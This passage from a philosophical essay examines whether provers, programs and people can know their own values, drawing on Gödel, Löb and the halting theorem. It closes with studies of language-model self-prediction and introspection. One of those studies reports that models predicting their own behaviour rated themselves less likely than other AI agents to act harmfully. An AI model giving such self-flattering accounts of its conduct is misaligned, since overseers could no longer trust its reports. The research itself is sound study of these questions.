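Beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false, but replacing knowledge with belief does not avoid the contradiction if the agent treats its beliefs as certain and draws every conclusion from them. Suppose such an agent believes that p lists exactly its beliefs and that they are all true. It can still follow the first two steps of the argument, so it comes to believe R. If it is also aware of its own beliefs, it believes that it believes R, so it believes that p lists R and that R is false. Its beliefs are then inconsistent, whether or not it is right about p.

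Gödel allowed that, by checking enough of a program's mathematical results, people might come to know "with empirical certainty" that all of them were correct, even without a proof. Similarly, Shapiro (2006) says in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* that an idealized reasoner that is machine e can't prove that it is machine e, but could have very good inductive evidence that it is.

For example, an agent might compare its own theorems with p's output for years, find no differences, and never discover an error in either. Suppose it ends up 99 per cent confident that p lists exactly its theorems, and 99 per cent confident that all its theorems are true. By the laws of probability, it should be at least 98 per cent confident of both together, and therefore of R, which follows from them. This is consistent because p lists only what the agent has proved, and the agent hasn't proved R. Benacerraf likewise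 allowed Maud to convince herself that her Gödel sentence is true, as long as she doesn't count this as a proof.

The problem returns if p lists everything the agent believes with at least 95 per cent confidence. R is then on the list, so R is false, and the agent is wrong to think that all its beliefs are true. A fallible agent could instead believe that about 99 in 100 of its beliefs are true, which doesn't imply R, and still know its own code exactly.

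## Which limits apply to knowing one's own values

Nadia says she values honesty above loyalty. She may be remembering a ranking she made long ago. She may be predicting her own behaviour, for example that she would report a friend who cheated in an exam. She may mean that she would still put honesty first however long she thought about it. Or she may be vouching for her own judgement, claiming that if she thinks honesty matters more, it does.

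All four are ordinary ways of claiming to know one's own values, and a program could make similar claims. Having its own source code helps a program much more with some of these claims than with others. Each theorem that might limit them applies only under particular conditions.

| Theorem | Conditions | A question about values that could meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Halting theorem, Rice's theorem | One method has to answer correctly about every program, with no time limit | For any agent at all, will its values ever change again? |
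| Time hierarchy theorem | The method has to predict agents that have time to run it and do the opposite | For any agent at all, what will it choose, worked out faster than it can choose? |
| Diagonal argument about published forecasts | The agent learns the forecast, and no forecast leaves its choice unchanged | What will I choose, now that I have heard the answer? |
| Gödel's second theorem, Löb's theorem | A consistent theory with computable axioms and enough arithmetic has to vouch for its own proofs | Is everything I can prove about right and wrong true? |

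The answers also depend on the kind of agent. An ideal prover reasons in a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic, has unlimited time, and accepts whatever it proves. A bounded program, like A, has fixed limits on time and proof length. A person like Nadia has limits too, but she doesn't reach most of her judgements by proof.

### Stored rankings and their causes

Suppose a program keeps a list of 100 outcomes, best first. To find out which of two outcomes it ranks higher, it checks which comes first in the list. The lookup always ends, it doesn't have to work for any other program, and it involves no proofs, so none of the theorems in the table applies.

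The program might instead store a separate verdict on each pair of outcomes, 4,950 in all. These verdicts could form a circle, with honesty above loyalty, loyalty above comfort and comfort above honesty. The program can check for this too by looking only at the 161,700 groups of three outcomes, because verdicts that contain a longer circle also contain a circle of three.

A programmer could make the program reorder its list every time it reads the list, so that every report is out of date. But a report of the list's order at noon remains correct however the list changes later. An agent can defy a statement only if it can change what the statement describes, and it can't change the past.

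For the same reason, diagonal limits don't apply to knowing what caused a value. Nadia may discover that she values honesty because her father's lies ruined the family. The discovery might weaken the value, but it wouldn't change where the value came from.

She could still be wrong about the causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. The people were mistaken about something that had already happened, and an observer with better evidence could have corrected them.

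A stored ranking may also have no effect on behaviour. A programmer can save a list called "values" that the program's decision-making code never reads. The program could then recite its ranking perfectly and still have no information about what it would choose.

### Choices and what it costs to list them

Suppose a program accepts or refuses an offer based on a set of yes/no features, such as whether the offer involves lying or whether it helps a friend. Each decision takes a millisecond. The program can learn what it would choose in every case by running its decision procedure on every combination of features.

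| Features | Situations | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 50 | About 1.1 quadrillion | 36,000 years |

A million computers working together could handle 50 features in 13 days, but ten more features would raise the time to 36 years. Self-reference doesn't cause this difficulty, since an outsider with a copy of the program would need just as much time.

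The program may need much less computation if its decision procedure is simple. Suppose it gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and accepts if the total is above zero. The 50 weights then describe all of its choices. To find out whether it would ever accept an offer that involves lying, the program can add the weight for lying to all the other positive weights and check whether the total is above zero. For arbitrary rules, this kind of question is the satisfiability problem, and nobody has found a method that answers it quickly for every rule.

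Sampling is a faster alternative. If the program tries 3,000 situations at random, which takes three seconds, and refuses in all of them, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it would accept in fewer than about one situation in 1,000. That may be enough. But with 50 features, one in 1,000 situations is still more than a trillion, and someone trying to exploit the program would look for those.

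A contrarian agent can make such a list too, as long as it counts the forecast it hears as one of the features.

Nadia can't list the situations she will meet, and some of them may depend on tiny details of the present. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines this kind of unpredictability with the theorems of logic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If ε measures the initial error, δ is the largest error we can tolerate, λ is the rate of growth and C is a constant, forecasts stop being useful after a time

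T = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)).

For example, if λ is 1 per day, C is 1, and we can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one, then T is about 6.9 days. Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely adds only another 6.9 days.

Ganguly claims, with a sketch of a proof, that no agent can in general work out how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. The agent would have to check its errors for every length of time and every starting point, a task Ganguly relates to the halting problem and Gödel's second theorem. The halting argument concerns arbitrary environments, so it leaves open whether an agent can find the horizon for its own environment. If the agent knows the growth rate, the formula gives an upper bound on that horizon. The argument from Gödel's theorem is weaker, because a theory that can't prove its own consistency may still prove that a particular simulation is accurate.

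A limit of this sort would affect Nadia's friends as much as Nadia. It might prevent all of them from predicting whether she will ever catch a friend cheating, but she could still know what she would do if she caught one.

### Reflection without a fixed end

A claim about what Nadia would think after unlimited reflection is harder to test, because there is no date on which to check it. A program could output "honesty" or "loyalty" each day and might change its verdict as it works through more arguments. Its settled view, if it has one, is the verdict it eventually stops changing.

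No total program can correctly tell, for every reflecting program, whether its current verdict will ever change. Given any program p, we can build a reflecting program that runs p for one more step each day and outputs "honesty" until p stops, then "loyalty" from then on. Its verdict changes if and only if p stops, so a general test for whether a verdict will change would solve the halting problem. A general method of finding the settled view would also solve it, since the settled view is "loyalty" if p stops and "honesty" if it doesn't.

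A reflecting program can also defeat any proposed test by running the test on its own code and then doing the opposite of what the test predicts.

Some reflecting programs never settle but keep switching between the two verdicts. Even a device that solved the halting problem couldn't tell, for every program, whether it settles.

Like the halting theorem, these results don't show that a particular agent can't know its settled view. An agent that weighs 40 arguments and then stops has finished after the fortieth. An agent with a fixed amount of memory and no new input must either settle or start repeating itself. If the rules allow only one change of mind, an agent that has changed its mind knows it won't do so again, but one that hasn't may learn nothing from how long it has gone without changing.

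Nadia could also rely on her record. Suppose she has put honesty first for 30 years. She assumes that her chance of changing her mind is unknown but the same each year, and that every value of it was equally likely before those 30 years. The probability that her view will last another n years is then 31/(31 + n). That is about 97 per cent for one more year, 51 per cent for another 30 and 3 per cent for another 1,000, and the probability that her view will last for ever is zero.

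The zero comes from her starting assumption, which gave no probability to a permanent view. If she had first given 10 per cent to a permanent view and spread the rest evenly as before, she would now be 77.5 per cent sure that her view was permanent. So the same 30 years of evidence can support very different answers about "for ever", while the answer for next year changes by only about two percentage points.

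*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) proves a theorem about a sequence of ever larger AI systems, each of which can solve every task that the one before it could. The share of tasks they solve can't fall and can't exceed 100 per cent, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If reflection worked like this, Nadia's progress would slow down in the same way.

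But the theorem does not establish when this happens, and a sequence can gain nothing for a thousand steps and then improve sharply. Reflection about values also tends to violate the assumption that later systems keep all the earlier solutions, because people who change their minds give up earlier views, some of which may have been right.

There may not even be a single settled view to find. Suppose Nadia is going to read one book defending honesty and another defending loyalty, and whichever she reads first will convince her and make her sceptical of the other. Her view after reading both depends on the order, so until somebody specifies the order, the question about her settled view has no definite answer, and a better method of prediction would not find one.

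### Löb's theorem and moral judgement

Löb's theorem is about what a theory can prove, and a judgement that honesty matters more than loyalty isn't obviously a proof of anything. To apply the theorem to moral reliability, we need a further premise:

Whatever the agent can prove about values, it also judges to be true, and it can prove this about itself.

Suppose an agent that meets this condition proves in T, "If I judge that honesty comes first, then it does." By the condition, it can also prove, "If I can prove that honesty comes first, then it does." By Löb's theorem, T then proves that honesty comes first. So the agent can certify its judgement only on questions it can already settle by proof. The condition allows the agent to have other sources of judgement, so adding moral intuitions to its proofs doesn't remove this limit.

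An ideal prover satisfies the premise by definition, and accepting less than perfect reliability doesn't help it. Suppose the prover considers a list of 100 claims about values and can refute six of them, including "cruelty is better than kindness". If T were inconsistent, T would prove all 100, and the prover would judge them all true, including the six it can refute. A proof that at most five of the prover's judgements on the list are false would therefore also prove T's consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

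A bounded program that counts only short proofs as judgements is less restricted, because it can certify each judgement individually if it has the resources for the long certificates described in the section on weaker kinds of self-certification.

The premise is false for people. Nadia overlooks many consequences of her principles and, more importantly, doesn't always accept the ones she notices. She could derive from "never lie" that she mustn't lie to an armed man who asks where her friend is hiding, but she would probably give up the principle instead of accepting that conclusion. A proof can change a person's judgement about its axioms, which never happens to the ideal prover.

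Löb's theorem therefore doesn't rule out Nadia having good grounds for trusting her moral judgement. Her difficulty is that to check her own moral judgements, she needs to know which of them were right, whereas a weather forecaster can find out whether it rained. If 990 of her last 1,000 judgements still seem right to her a year later, she has learned that her views are stable, but they could be stable even if they were wrong.

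Programs can face this difficulty even where Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Suppose a small component of a program always recommends the option that harms the fewest people, and T contains the axiom that this option is the right one. T can easily prove that the component's recommendations are right. If another program had an axiom that the right option is the one that harms the most people, it could give an equally short proof that a component recommending that option is always right. The two programs differ in their axioms about what is right, and arithmetic can't supply those axioms. If none of T's axioms contained the word "right", T could prove only those claims about right actions that are true whatever the word means.

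### Extending the theorems beyond arithmetic

Popular writers often draw much broader conclusions. Franzén wrote *Gödel's Theorem* (2005) to correct such claims. Publicity for the book quotes a general reference book as reporting that people have taken the theorem to imply that "you'll never entirely understand yourself". In the introduction, as quoted in *Response / critical review of Franzen's Gödel book*, Franzén calls many references to the theorem outside formal logic "rather obviously nonsensical".

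One argument Franzén criticized, from the physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking, is that physics can never be complete because any physical theory contains arithmetic. According to a review of his book by the philosopher Zach, Franzén replied that Gödel's theorem shows that the arithmetical part of such a theory is incomplete, but doesn't show that its description of the physical world is.

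The reply also applies to values. We can add 4,950 axioms to Peano arithmetic to specify how a program ranks each pair of the 100 outcomes on its list. The resulting theory is still incomplete, but it settles every question about which of those outcomes the program prefers.

Zach thinks Franzén is sometimes too quick to dismiss respectable philosophical arguments, and that the theorems can be useful in philosophy once the question is precise enough. He is right about some precise questions about values. Suppose an ideal prover refuses every offer except those whose number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. It can decide on any particular offer by checking a single proof. Since T is consistent, it will refuse every offer, but it can't prove this fairly simple fact about its own choices, because that would be a proof of T's consistency.

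Gödel was careful about the scope of such claims. Fano and Graziani (2011), in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge*, quote his remark about a mind that is equivalent to a finite machine "in the realm of pure mathematics" and can't completely understand its own functioning. He added that the mind would mistake this inability for a sign that it was boundless. We can't infer from the remark whether such a mind could know what it cared about.

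Majumdar's paper is more careful than the popular versions because it lists the assumptions that Franzén's criticism calls for. Majumdar assumes that a formal theory meeting the conditions of Gödel's theorems represents the system's reasoning, and concludes that every such system leaves some logical tasks unsolved and cannot fully verify itself.

The argument is weakest where it connects the theory to the system. A language model may contradict itself from one conversation to the next, and it isn't clear which consistent theory would represent its reasoning. The proof also has a gap. Majumdar counts a task as solved when the system produces a valid solution, but then infers that the system can't solve the task of deciding a sentence because the theory neither proves nor refutes it. That follows only if proof in the theory is the system's only way of getting the answer right. The result also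 doesn't estimate how common the unsolved tasks are or show that they include questions about values.

### Verdicts for provers, programs and people

| | Ideal prover | Bounded program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a stored ranking | No barrier | No barrier | No barrier from the theorems, but there may be no ranking to read |
| Knowing one's choices in finitely many situations | Computable if its decision procedure always stops | Computable, but possibly far too slow | Depends on memory, self-observation and how well she imagines the situation |
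| Knowing what one would endorse after open-ended reflection | No method works for every agent, though some agents can prove the answer | Must settle or repeat if memory is fixed and there is no new input, but may take too long to find out which | Evidence for the near future, and an answer about "for ever" that depends on her assumptions |
| Certifying that one's value judgements are reliable | Impossible by its own proofs, except on questions it can already settle | Possible for short proofs, at the cost of long certificates | Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly, and the problem is finding an independent standard |

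### Why self-predictions fail in practice

When Nadia wrongly predicts what she will do, she may have defied her own forecast. She may also know little about her habits, answer differently each time someone asks, or find that the situation isn't as she imagined it. Experiments can separate these explanations. If she defied the forecast, sealing it in an envelope until she has chosen should make it more accurate. If she knows little about her habits, sealing it won't help, and a friend with a record of her choices may predict them better than she does.

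Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared self-predictions with outsiders' predictions for 12 model configurations on nine tests of behaviour. One test measured, for each exam subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they had no such relation.

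| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given an outline of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model sees its own record from other parts of the test | 0.19 |
| A separate model sees the same record | 0.28 |
| The model sees the exact test questions and predicts itself | 0.24 |
| The model sees the same questions and predicts "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
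| Other models see the questions and predict themselves | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of the other models, averaged | 0.53 |

Noise doesn't explain the poor results. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how well a perfect predictor could do given the random variation in the measurements, and the typical model reached only about 27 per cent of that level, even when it was given the exact questions. Changed circumstances can't be the main cause either, at least on the single-exchange tests, where the model was given everything that defined the situation. On the longer tests it was given only the opening, so some of the error may come from the difficulty of predicting a long interaction.

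Self-reference doesn't seem to explain the models' poor predictions. If it did, they should have done better when the question wasn't about themselves, but the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 was too small to be reliable. Their predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. They seem to have had a general idea of how AI systems behave and very little information about themselves. They were also biased in their own favour. On the tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, their estimates from an outline were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

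An earlier experiment found much better self-knowledge of a narrower kind. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary people. Each person chose between two options of one type, such as flats or refrigerators, based on five features with randomly chosen weights. The weights never appeared in the training data. The models then made new choices, from which Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighing each feature.

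The correlations between reported and estimated weights were 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models. They were only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which hadn't been trained on the choices, so common sense about flats and refrigerators can't explain the result. After the models were trained to report the weights accurately for half the imaginary people, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models' access to these preferences had been incomplete, but no theorem prevented training from improving it.

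Researchers disagree about whether the information behind such results comes from a special kind of access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models trained on the same task. Critics replied that a model best predicts models similar to it, and that every model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that a difference in training data could produce the same advantage without introspection.

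Blandfort and Pawar did find one error that comes from self-reference. They trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some of the models' predictions but also changed how they behaved, so the models had learned to describe their earlier behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because the description is correct only if learning it leaves the behaviour unchanged. Measuring the new behaviour and training again might make the description match, as repeated polls did for one of the pollsters in an earlier section, but the behaviour could also swing back and forth without ever matching the description.
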